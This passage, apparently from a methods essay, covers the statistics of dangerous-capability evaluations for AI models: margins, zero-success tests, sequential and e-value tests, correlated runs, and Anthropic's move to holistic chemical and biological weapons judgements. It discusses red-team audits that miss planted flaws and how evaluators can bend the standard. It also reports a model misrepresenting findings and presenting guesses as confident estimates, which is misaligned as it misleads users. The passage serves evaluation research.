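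*Safety Cases* (2024) also supports using a margin. It considers the argument that a system is safe because it is incapable of causing a catastrophe conservative only when the developer demonstrates a large margin of safety, because new tools and software could make a model more capable after release. Observing no successes does not by itself establish such a margin, but passing a test against p0 does if p0 is well below the rate that would be dangerous.

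### What the test costs a safe model

Under the zero-success rule, models that are safe but not completely incapable often don't pass. With a margin of 10%, a model passes only if it has no successes in 29 trials. A model whose true success rate is 2%, a fifth of the margin, has a probability of 0.98^29, or about 56%, of passing, so it is wrongly rejected nearly half the time.

Because n is roughly 3/p0, the chance of passing is close to 0.05^(p/p0), so it depends mainly on the ratio of the true rate p to the margin p0. A model whose true rate is a tenth of the margin passes about 74% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, its true rate must be about one twenty-eighth of the margin.

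Evaluators can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few successes. The following designs all use a margin of 10% and a 5% significance level.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 10% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 4.7% | 93% |

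Protection against dangerous models is about the same in every row. The extra trials benefit only the developer of a safe model, so it is reasonable to let the developer decide whether to run them. The design that allows three successes takes about 775 trials for a margin of 1% and about 7,750 for a margin of 0.1%.

A sequential test can reduce the number of trials needed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The evaluators choose a clearly safe rate p1 as well as the margin p0. After each trial, they update the ratio of the results' probability under p1 to their probability under p0. The ratio starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) and each success by p1/p0. The evaluators stop and pass the model if the ratio reaches an upper limit, and stop without passing it if the ratio reaches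 a lower limit.

With p0 at 10% and p1 at 2%, each failed trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.089 and each success divides it by 5. Suppose the model passes if the ratio reaches 20 and does not pass if it falls to 0.1. A model that never succeeds then passes after 36 trials. A model with a true success rate of 2% passes about 94% of the time. Testing it takes a little over 50 trials on average, about 30% fewer than the 76 that the fixed design needs for almost the same chance of passing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

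The high limit of 20 is 1 divided by 5%, and a model at or above the margin has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *agent-risk* (2026), which develops a sequential test for certifying AI agents, proves this kind of guarantee without assuming that the trials are independent. The guarantee requires only that each episode's probability of harm is at or above the harm limit, whatever happened in earlier episodes. Evaluators do need independence to calculate how often a safe agent will pass.

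### Why the standard must not move

Evaluators can easily break the guarantee without intending to. Suppose they plan 29 trials and see one success. They could continue to 46 trials, where the table allows one success, then to 61 if they see a second, and to 76 if they see a third. Each design on its own has an error rate below 5%, but evaluators who keep extending the test this way would pass a model with a true success rate of 10% about 10% of the time.

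Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation, and is willing to go on indefinitely, will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. They propose sequential tests for auditors who choose each new case in light of earlier results, as red teams (groups that try to make a system fail) do. These tests allow the auditor to stop at any time, but passing a system takes longer than finding a flaw. An auditor who knew where to look could demonstrate a flaw with 15 to 25 observations. To pass a system, the auditor has to set a budget for finding a flaw, and the paper proves that no valid test can usefully pass the system before the auditor has used up that budget. In the paper's simulations, auditors with poor search strategies also often passed systems with a planted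 flaw. Those results were mathematically correct for the particular audits, but the systems were not robust.

As well as changing the sample size, evaluators can set the margin just above whatever upper bound they observe. The 5% error rate then has no meaning, because no model would reliably fail the test, however often it succeeds at the task. The pressure to do this is probably strongest when a finished model is waiting for release.

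If evaluators discover that a margin fixed in advance, p0, was too strict, they can still argue for a new value and apply it to the next model or to new data from the same one. But they cannot use the result that prompted the change as confirmatory evidence under the new margin.

### How far a clean record should change anyone's mind

The binomial test tells evaluators which rates they can exclude. It does not tell them how strongly a clean record favours one low rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under a higher harm rate divided by its probability under a lower one. If a model gives no harmful output in n independent trials, the ratio is

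Λ = [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n

Kaur uses the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful material. A result of 520 harmless outputs is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a probability of 43%, so the result barely distinguishes a model from one that is twice as safe. One harmful output among the 520 would be stronger evidence, favoring the higher rate by a factor of 1.54.

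The same 520 harmless outputs are strong evidence about higher harm rates, because they are nearly 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The zero-success rule requires 299 prompts at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. Seven of the eight benchmark suites in the paper meet the first requirement, but none meets the second, since the largest has 2,100 prompts.

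Kaur's trials measure whether a model will produce harmful text, which depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, but the arithmetic is the same for a capability. No successes in 520 attempts can be convincing evidence that the success rate is below one margin and nearly worthless as evidence that it is below a much smaller one. A developer who reports the result without a margin has therefore left out what determines its value as evidence.

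The likelihood ratio also gives a reason to question the conventional 5% level. Kaur derives the required ratio from two judgements, the odds that the model is dangerous before testing, O, and the cost of releasing a dangerous model relative to the cost of an unnecessary delay, L. A developer who wants to minimise expected cost should release the model only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (L · O)

If the odds are even and a wrongful release is a hundred times as bad as a delay, Λ must be no more than 0.01. Separating a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% this strongly takes 915 clean trials, and separating 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204. For the most serious harms a ratio of 100 looks low, and 5% may then be too lenient. Nobody can measure L precisely, but a developer who uses 5% has implicitly made a judgement about it.

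### Repeated runs on the same tasks

All of these counts assume independent trials, but evaluators often run a model several times on each of a few tasks. The claim is usually broader than those tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, describes evaluation as an inference about a whole family of tasks from a small part of it. For example, a cyberattack evaluation supports a claim about networks that the evaluators did not build.

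Suppose that evaluators give a model 30 tasks, run each one ten times, and see 300 failures. If they treat these as 300 independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate is just under 1%. But the model might reliably complete 9% of the tasks in the family and never complete the rest. It would then fail all 300 runs whenever the 30 tasks happened to miss that 9%, which has a probability of 0.91^30, or about 6%. The data cannot exclude this possibility at the 5% level. The bound that allows for it is

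1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

which is the same bound that 30 single runs would give. Running each task a thousand times would not lower it.

Repeated runs of a model on the same task often give the same result. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs on the same problem, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.74. The design effect, the factor by which this correlation reduces the useful sample size, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.74, the design effect is about 7.7, so 300 runs provide roughly as much information about new tasks as 39 independent ones. In the programming study, confidence intervals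 that ignored the correlation were about half as wide as they should have been, and unlimited repetition could have narrowed the correct intervals by at most 23%.

This is harder to correct when every run fails, because the results contain no variation from which to estimate ρ. Evaluators must take ρ from other models or similar tasks, or assume the worst and count each task once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues), developed at the UK AI Security Institute, offers a way to model evaluations with several nested levels. Such statistical models are useful when the results vary, but with no successes, their estimates would depend heavily on the evaluators' assumptions.

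Common software can hide the problem. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, so if those are all zero, every new sample is zero too. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of 56 research tasks with three trials each, uses a bootstrap over tasks. For most models this is an improvement on the usual formula. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 23.2% gets an interval from 13.7% to 33.9%, while the usual formula would give about 6 points on each side. But two models that passed no tasks each get an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. The zero-success formula gives an upper bound of 5.2% for no successes in 56 tasks.

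*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a case where the true success rate was known. A random scheduler had exactly one chance in 70 of completing a certain kind of task, and it failed all 256 times. The bootstrap again gave an interval of zero width. The probability of 256 straight failures was about 2.5%, so a zero-success test at the 5% level with a margin of one in 70 would have wrongly concluded that the scheduler's success rate was below the margin. But the test limits the probability of such an error to a known level, α, whereas the zero-width interval excludes every success rate except zero.

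Repeated runs also don't establish how likely an attacker is to succeed with more attempts than the evaluators made. If a model completes a task once in a thousand attempts, 16 runs will almost always produce 16 failures, but someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of success. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n runs per task do not generally determine the chance of success within more than n attempts, however many tasks the evaluators use. In public data on mathematics and programming problems, with 16 runs per problem, the highest rate of failing all 1,000 attempts that fit the results was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another. When a model fails all ten runs on each of 30 tasks, the paper's bound limits the average chance of success to 9.5% within ten attempts, but only to 63%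 within 100.

The simplest remedy is to treat each task as one trial. Evaluators give the model as many attempts at each task as a real attacker could plausibly make, and count the task as a success if any attempt succeeds. The 29, 299 and 2,995 are then numbers of tasks, and p0 is the share of tasks that the model can complete within that many attempts.

### Whether anyone can afford the test

One objection is that dangerous successes may be so rare that no evaluator could run enough trials. Computing costs are often not the main difficulty. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, puts a single trial at between $0.01 and $1.00 in model fees, so 2,995 trials would cost about $3,000 at most. Long tasks cost more, and trials with human participants cost far more. For a claim about a family of tasks, writing and checking thousands of different tasks is the expensive part. Zhou,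 Wen and their co-authors reach the same conclusion about programming problems, and recommend doing a small pilot with repeated runs, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

Evaluators can also divide a long task into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues did this with a four-step task, and two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at every step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses those results. If the steps satisfy the paper's assumptions, 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing all four steps in one uninterrupted pass is at most about one in 16,600. To show this by running the whole task, evaluators would need about 61,000 failures in a row.

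The saving comes from multiplying small probabilities, and it disappears if the steps are not independent. Suppose a model passes both of two steps when it finds the right approach and neither when it doesn't. If it finds that approach 10% of the time, it passes both steps 10% of the time, not 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that there is no other route to the goal and that a model does no better from positions it reaches on its own than from the prepared ones. The milestone runs test none of these assumptions. In earlier work that the paper cites, milestone estimates understated how often models completed the whole task.

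The result also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. If each failure sends the model back to the beginning, the record is enough to put the overall chance of success below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual steps. If the model keeps its progress, the limit is ten attempts. Milestones are therefore a reasonable answer to the cost objection for tasks where a failure forces a fresh start, such as an intrusion that defenders would detect and shut down. They help much less for work that an attacker can save and resume.

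Better elicitation can also replace many trials. Kaur compares a fixed set of prompts with an expert red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. At a harm rate of 0.1%, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts. The percentages are illustrative, and evaluators would have to measure the 90% figure on a model known to have the capability. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the last.

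For some margins no such method will be enough. Kaur calculates that if a harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials could not halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it. The developer then needs other kinds of evidence. It should not choose a wider margin to suit the number of trials it can run, a practice that the European Medicines Agency rejects for drugs. An evaluator with 299 clean trials can say that the success rate is below 1%. If the hazard threshold calls for 0.1%, the evaluator has not shown that the model meets it, however expensive the additional trials would be.

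### What to fix before testing

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. It asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. It also asks for the number of runs, the uncertainty and the elicitation methods. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it registered nothing. A test against p0 needs most of the same information, but the developer has to commit to it in a record dated before the first trial.

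The central commitment can be short. A developer might write that it will claim its model, with specified tools and up to 50 attempts per task, completes fewer than 1% of the tasks in a specified family. It would make this claim if the model completes no more than three of 780 tasks drawn at random from that family. This fixes the margin, the unit of the trial, the sample size and the pass rule. A model that completes exactly 1% of tasks would pass less than 5% of the time, and one that completes 0.2% would pass about 93% of the time. If the evaluators prefer a sequential test, they need to fix p1 and the two limits instead, and a maximum number of trials after which they will call the result unresolved.

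The margin's unit, such as prompts or individual responses, needs particular care. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that the card supports an estimate of the rate per prompt, between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the rate per response, because it does not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and no information about dependence between trials.

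The protocol should also fix the scoring rule and the treatment of broken runs. *FrontierPhysics* counts a trial with no valid result as a failure. That is sensible for a benchmark of achievement because it prevents a model from gaining by crashing. In a test for the absence of a capability, however, every crash counted this way makes the model look safer. Clinical statisticians have the same problem with patients who stop taking their medicine. Evaluators should repeat broken runs or, if they cannot, count them as successes.

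A developer that tests several capabilities has to decide what it will claim, because the claim determines whether it must correct for multiple tests. If it makes ten separate claims, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one false reassurance is about 40%. This would be the case for a model with ten capabilities exactly at their margins. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections, Bonferroni's and Simes's. Bonferroni's divides α by the number of tests, which for ten capabilities and a margin of 1% raises the zero-success requirement from 299 trials to 528. No correction is necessary if the developer will release the model only when it passes all ten tests. A wrongful release then requires the model to pass the test for every dangerous capability it has, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing each of those tests. Schuirmann's pair of one-sided tests needs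 no correction for the same reason.

Finally, the protocol should say what happens after a model fails. A second test on fresh tasks is acceptable, but a dangerous model that gets two tests at the 5% level has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one. To allow a retest, evaluators can run each test at the 2.5% level. The developer should give the whole plan to someone who can later confirm it. If details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the published report.

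## The case for reporting an upper bound without a verdict

Fixing a margin in advance limits the chance of passing a dangerous model, but it does not justify the margin. Koobs and Koning argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, so their formal guarantee is about a number they struggle to defend. Koobs and Koning would have evaluators report how large the effect could still be and let the decision-maker choose the acceptable level. The reported figure, which they call a data-dependent margin, is an upper confidence bound that exceeds the true effect with probability at least 1 − α.

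Their argument is especially relevant to AI models. Evaluators don't have decades of placebo-controlled trials from which to derive a margin, and the people who read the results face different decisions.

### How the bound comes from a family of tests

Suppose a model attempts 600 hacking tasks, drawn at random from a specified family, and completes three. Evaluators who had set a margin of 1% would get a p-value of 0.15 from the binomial test. They could report only that they had not shown the success rate to be below 1%.

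Evaluators who followed Koobs and Koning would apply the same test to every possible margin. A margin of 2% gives a p-value of 0.002 and a margin of 1.5% gives 0.02, so the data exclude both at the 5% level. The p-value reaches 0.05 at a margin of about 1.29%. The data exclude only rates above that, so the evaluators would report 1.29% as the upper bound.

Although the evaluators run many tests, only the test at the true rate can make the bound wrong. If the true rate is 1.4%, the evaluators are right to exclude any higher rate. The bound can fall below 1.4% only if the test at 1.4% rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. Koobs and Koning prove that the bound is valid exactly when every test in the family is valid.

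According to Koobs and Koning, Westlake was in effect proposing such a bound in the 1970s, and Hauck and Anderson suggested in 1986 that researchers plot the bounds for all confidence levels. The statisticians who later recommended these bounds saw them as an informal description of the data, but Koobs and Koning want them to replace the test.

### What a decision-maker can do with the bound

A company deciding whether to offer this model to vetted security firms might accept a success rate of up to 2%, while one deciding whether to publish the model's weights, which anyone could then download and modify, might accept only 0.5%. An upper bound of 1.29% is low enough for the first company but too high for the second. If the first company had been told only that the test at 1% failed, it would not have known whether the model met its 2% limit. Readers who prefer a fixed margin can still check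 whether the bound lies below it.

The bound also limits how badly a decision can turn out. Suppose that, for each possible decision, the loss never falls as the success rate rises. Whenever the bound is above the true rate, the loss calculated at the bound is then at least as large as the true loss. Therefore

Pr(true loss ≤ loss calculated at the bound) ≥ 1 − α

In an invented example, publishing the weights causes a loss of 1,000 units times the success rate. Restricted access causes a loss of 200 units times the rate, plus 4 units for the benefits that other users miss. Withholding the model causes a loss of 12 units whatever the rate. At a rate of 1.29%, the three losses are 12.9, 6.6 and 12 units, so restricted access has the smallest worst-case loss.

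In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) study this way of choosing, in which the decision-maker treats the confidence set as a list of all plausible values. Koobs and Koning extend the guarantee to any decision, including one made after seeing the data and for other reasons. A manager who published the weights anyway could still say with 95% confidence that the loss would be at most 12.9 units.

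A test with a fixed margin is enough when the loss depends only on whether the effect is above or below a single threshold. If a law required expensive safeguards for any model with a success rate of 1% or more, the cost of compliance would jump at 1%, and a developer could learn all it needed to know about that cost from a test at 1%. The harm from cyberattacks probably has no such jump. Koobs and Koning suggest that if real losses often depended on a single threshold, people would find it easier to choose a margin. This is plausible but not conclusive, because people may agree that a threshold exists without knowing where it is.

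### Choosing the confidence level after the results

The bound of 1.29% has 95% confidence only if the evaluators chose that level before seeing the data. The same data give 1.11% at 90% confidence and 1.66% at 99%, and an evaluator who picks one after seeing all three loses the guarantee.

Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, describes an analyst who claims significance at the 1% level if the p-value is below 0.01 and otherwise uses the 5% level. If the null hypothesis is true, every claim at the 1% level is false, because the analyst chooses that level only when the test has already rejected the null hypothesis at 1%.

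The same habit can distort decisions. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines officials who can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work, the losses are 20, 100 and 500 units respectively. The officials want to keep their expected loss to 1 unit if the vaccine does not work, so they vaccinate the largest group for which the p-value multiplied by the loss is at most 1. Their expected loss is actually 2.6 units. In a similar example, where the data also influence which actions the officials consider, it is 3 units.

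Koning and Grünwald both recommend e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give the bettor no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most one in 20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and an e-value of 100 is enough at the 1% level.

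To see why the analyst can choose the level afterwards, give each false claim a weight of 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. With a level of 5% fixed in advance, the average weight is at most 5% × 20 = 1. For the analyst in Koning's example, it is

(4% × 20) + (1% × 100) = 1.8

With e-values, the analyst can claim level α only if the e-value is at least 1/α. The weight of a claim then never exceeds the e-value, so its average is at most 1 however the analyst chooses α. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) shows that any rule that cannot be improved upon must use e-values, for several kinds of after-the-fact choice.

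The likelihood ratio in the previous section's sequential test is an e-value. If the evaluators choose 0.3% in advance as the safe rate, three successes in 600 tasks give an e-value of about 97 against a rate of 2%, but only 1.8 against a rate of 1%. Testing every margin this way gives an upper bound on the success rate at each confidence level.

| Confidence level | Ordinary upper bound | Upper bound from e-values |
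|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

A reader may choose any bound in the last column after seeing the results, but these bounds are looser, and their guarantee holds on average over the levels a reader might choose, not separately for each one. The evaluators must still choose the e-value's formula, including the safe rate, before they see the data. Grünwald cautions that for many statistical problems, researchers have developed p-values but not yet e-values.

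E-values also make it easy to combine studies, because the product of two independent e-values is another e-value. If the evaluators repeated the study on 600 new tasks and got the same result, the 95% bound would fall from 1.6% to about 1.3%. The combined bound is valid even if they ran the second study only because the first had disappointed them. With ordinary p-values, continuing for that reason would invalidate the guarantee.

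### A bound on model introspection

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used a data-dependent margin to study whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. This ability would be useful for oversight rather than dangerous, but the statistical problem is the same. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight models, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from unaltered runs.

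The largest experiment had 11,216 usable pairs of runs from two models. Ferrara measured the probability that a model reports a change more strongly in an altered run than in an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and the models scored about 50.07%. The advantage was tiny but statistically significant, so the models would have passed a superiority test for some ability to introspect.

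Ferrara reports the smallest margins that an equivalence test could support, rather than setting one. These were 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, 0.125 at the 1% level and 0.15 at the 0.01% level. The data could not exclude an advantage of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). Ferrara then argues that no monitoring scheme could use such a weak signal. This judgement came after the results, but few readers are likely to dispute it, because any useful level of introspection would be far above the bound.

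The study's bound accounts for sampling error under one scoring rule, but not for doubt about the rule itself, which can matter a lot. Ferrara had dropped pairs that contained unreadable answers. Counting those answers as reports of no change moved another measure of discrimination, for which zero means chance, from +0.0039 to −0.1217.

### The Bayesian form

A Bayesian analysis gives decision-makers the probability that the effect exceeds any level they care about. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the study, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, three successes in 600 tasks give a 65% probability that the true rate is above 0.5%, a 15% probability that it is above 1%, and a 0.2% probability that it is above 2%.

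The 95% in an ordinary confidence bound describes how often the method would give a correct bound over repeated studies. Many people misread the bound as giving such probabilities. A Bayesian can also average the losses over the posterior instead of using the worst plausible case. With the invented losses above, the expected loss is 6.6 units for publishing the weights and 5.3 for restricted access, so restricted access is still the better choice, but by much less.

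The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the prior. If the analyst uses one with an average rate of 1% that carries about as much information as 100 earlier tasks, the probability that the true rate is above 1% falls from 15% to 8%. Choosing the prior after seeing the results gives a developer much the same freedom as choosing the margin.

Bayesian methods do not avoid the trade-off between errors either. Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, recount a dispute over a Bayesian test that detected true equivalence more often than the two one-sided tests, but also declared equivalence falsely more often. Campbell and Gustafson replied that the methods perform about equally well when set to the same error rate.

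### Objections from medical statistics

In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson (2021) object that a researcher who sets the margin just outside the observed confidence interval will always declare equivalence. They accept that a researcher with no margin can just report the interval, but say this "lacks the formalism of equivalence testing".

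Koobs and Koning agree that a test against such a margin controls no error rate. They reply that nobody needs to run that test, because the bound has its own guarantee and is more useful to a decision-maker than a verdict. This is convincing as long as the report contains only the bound. If its author also concludes from the bound that the effect is negligible, Campbell and Gustafson's objection applies in full.

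Ng (2003), in *Issues of simultaneous tests for noninferiority and superiority*, raised a different problem, in which a researcher tests many margins and claims the narrowest one that passes. This does not inflate the type I error, but as the number of margins grows, the probability that a second trial would confirm the claim approaches one half. The claimed margin is then very close to the first trial's bound, and the second trial's bound is about as likely to fall above the first as below it. Ng therefore regarded such results as exploratory.

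Ng's argument is a good reason not to treat 1.29% as a stable property of the model, and to be careful when a bound only just meets someone's tolerance. It does not make the bound invalid, because two different bounds can both be correct. Koyama and Westfall also questioned Ng's advice to choose one test in advance. They found that testing for both non-inferiority and superiority generally led to smaller losses than choosing one, except when the two treatments were very likely to be equivalent.

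The European Medicines Agency says in its draft guideline that conclusions should typically rest on the margin fixed in advance, not on the observed interval. The agency is concerned about trials that make several claims. A company that tests ever narrower margins on its main outcome and also makes claims about secondary outcomes has more than one chance to be wrong. The agency would allow conclusions at several margins if the company planned for them and corrected for the number of tests.

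AI evaluators who report on many capabilities need the same kind of correction. To have 95% confidence that ten bounds all hold, they can calculate each bound at 99.5% confidence.

The agency and Koobs and Koning partly agree. The agency always wants to see the confidence interval, and it says that passing a margin does not guarantee approval, because regulators still have to weigh all the benefits and risks. Koobs and Koning find nothing inherently wrong with fixed-margin tests. The two sides disagree about which result a regulator should demand, and Koobs and Koning would ask for the bound unless the regulator's own loss depends on one value.

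### When the developer sees the bound first

The main worry for AI is that a developer will declare the bound acceptable after seeing it. The bound would still be valid, but nothing would protect the public from a dangerous release. The limit on losses helps little, because it covers only the losses the decision-maker counts. In Koobs and Koning's main example, the decision-maker is a food regulator concerned with public health, but an AI developer often judges its own model, gains from releasing it, and bears only part of the harm.

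Fixing the decision rule separately would answer much of this worry. Before the evaluation, a company's board or a regulator could publish a rule like the following:

- If the 95% bound is below 0.5%, the developer may publish the weights.
- If it is from 0.5% to 2%, the developer may offer only monitored access.
- If it is above 2%, the developer must withhold the model.

The model with three successes in 600 tasks would qualify for monitored access. The rule also restores the protection of a fixed margin, because a model can get more freedom than its true success rate allows only if the bound falls below that rate, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any number of cut-offs, so no correction is needed.

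The cut-offs are still margins that someone has to defend, so the rule still has the problem that led Koobs and Koning to reject fixed margins. Its advantage is that the evaluators' result does not depend on the cut-offs. If a regulator later decides that 0.5% was too lenient, or another country prefers 0.2%, either can apply its own limit to the same bound.

It matters who sets the cut-offs and what they know at the time. Campbell and Gustafson point out that a test is valid if the margin is independent of the data, even if nobody specified it in advance. They describe a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza that failed to show superiority and had no non-inferiority margin. The FDA applied its standard margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper bound on the difference was 0.3, so the FDA accepted that the drug was non-inferior.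 The company could not have chosen 0.4 to fit its results, because the figure was already standard.

A margin fixed early can still be too generous if an interested party chooses it. The developers of ximelagatran set their own margin, an increase of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and related events, and the drug met it in two trials. The FDA's advisers found the margin too generous. They also worried about liver damage, and voted unanimously that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set the margin, because researchers have an incentive to publish. AI developers have at least as strong an incentive to release their models.

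## The case for an overall judgement without a numerical margin

When Anthropic concludes that a model cannot help people develop new biological weapons, its staff have weighed benchmark scores, expert ratings and their own experience with the model, and judged that it has not crossed a threshold they describe in words. They do not test the model against a fixed margin or report an upper bound on how much it helps. This approach gives the company a great deal of discretion, but also lets it use evidence that no single test could capture. Anthropic adopted the approach after trying something closer to fixed tests.

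### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

Under the voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that Anthropic published in September 2023, the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level, and it committed to pause if it could not. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records that in October 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a requirement for a "6x buffer" because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be, which is much the same complaint that Koobs and Koning make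 about margins.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, goes further. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it doesn't specify how. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

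A fixed margin would not have removed this ambiguity, because Anthropic would still have had to decide what to do about an unresolved result. It chose to apply the relevant safeguards, which is what a cautious regulator would want after a failed non-inferiority test. But a margin would have let outsiders see how far the evidence fell short.

Fixed thresholds can also discourage honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to adopt very costly safeguards or stop development if it declared a threshold crossed. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it. A numerical margin that triggered a pause would create the same incentive, and a developer might choose tests that make it easier to stay within the margin.

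Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to see it more favourably because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In the policy, Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

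### Weighing the evidence on new weapons

The fullest recent example is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon capable of catastrophic harm.

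Nobody can measure the second capability directly, because that would mean developing such a weapon. Anthropic instead tests some of the skills involved. In one test, Mythos 5.1 analysed measurements of RNA sequences and designed new sequences, and its average scores were above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. In another, it predicted which modified virus shells would assemble correctly, and it outperformed a specialised protein model. Anthropic had designated both levels of performance as notable.

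Anthropic still found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It regards the skills in these two tests as necessary but not sufficient for designing new weapons. A low score would therefore have been good evidence that the model could not do the whole job, but a high score proves little by itself. Once a model does well on such tests, a finding that it lacks the capability has to rest on something else.

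The overall judgement for Mythos 5.1 rests mainly on weaknesses that experts and other testers observed when using it. The model rarely produced ideas that they considered new. It accepted a user's framing of a problem instead of challenging it, and overlooked how errors would accumulate over a long project. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it gave confident technical estimates that turned out to be guesses. Users needed expertise to catch these mistakes.

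The best argument for an overall judgement is that a margin on the RNA score alone would have classed Mythos 5.1 as dangerous because of one narrow skill, without counting failures that could ruin a real weapons project. Several weak findings can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and evaluators make three independent observations, each three times as likely if it has not. One observation reduces the chance to 25%, and all three reduce it to 1 in 28, or about 4%.

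The calculation fails if the observations share a cause. Participants in the human-run exercises generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, although it saw similar ones in the final model. It says this modestly reduces its confidence. If a single defect in the tested version caused all three imaginary observations, they would count as one, and the probability would still be 25%.

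The number of experts also matters. The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, but Anthropic describes the ratings of only three chemistry experts for Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Even if these three were a random sample of chemistry experts, the zero-success formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the share who would award a 4.

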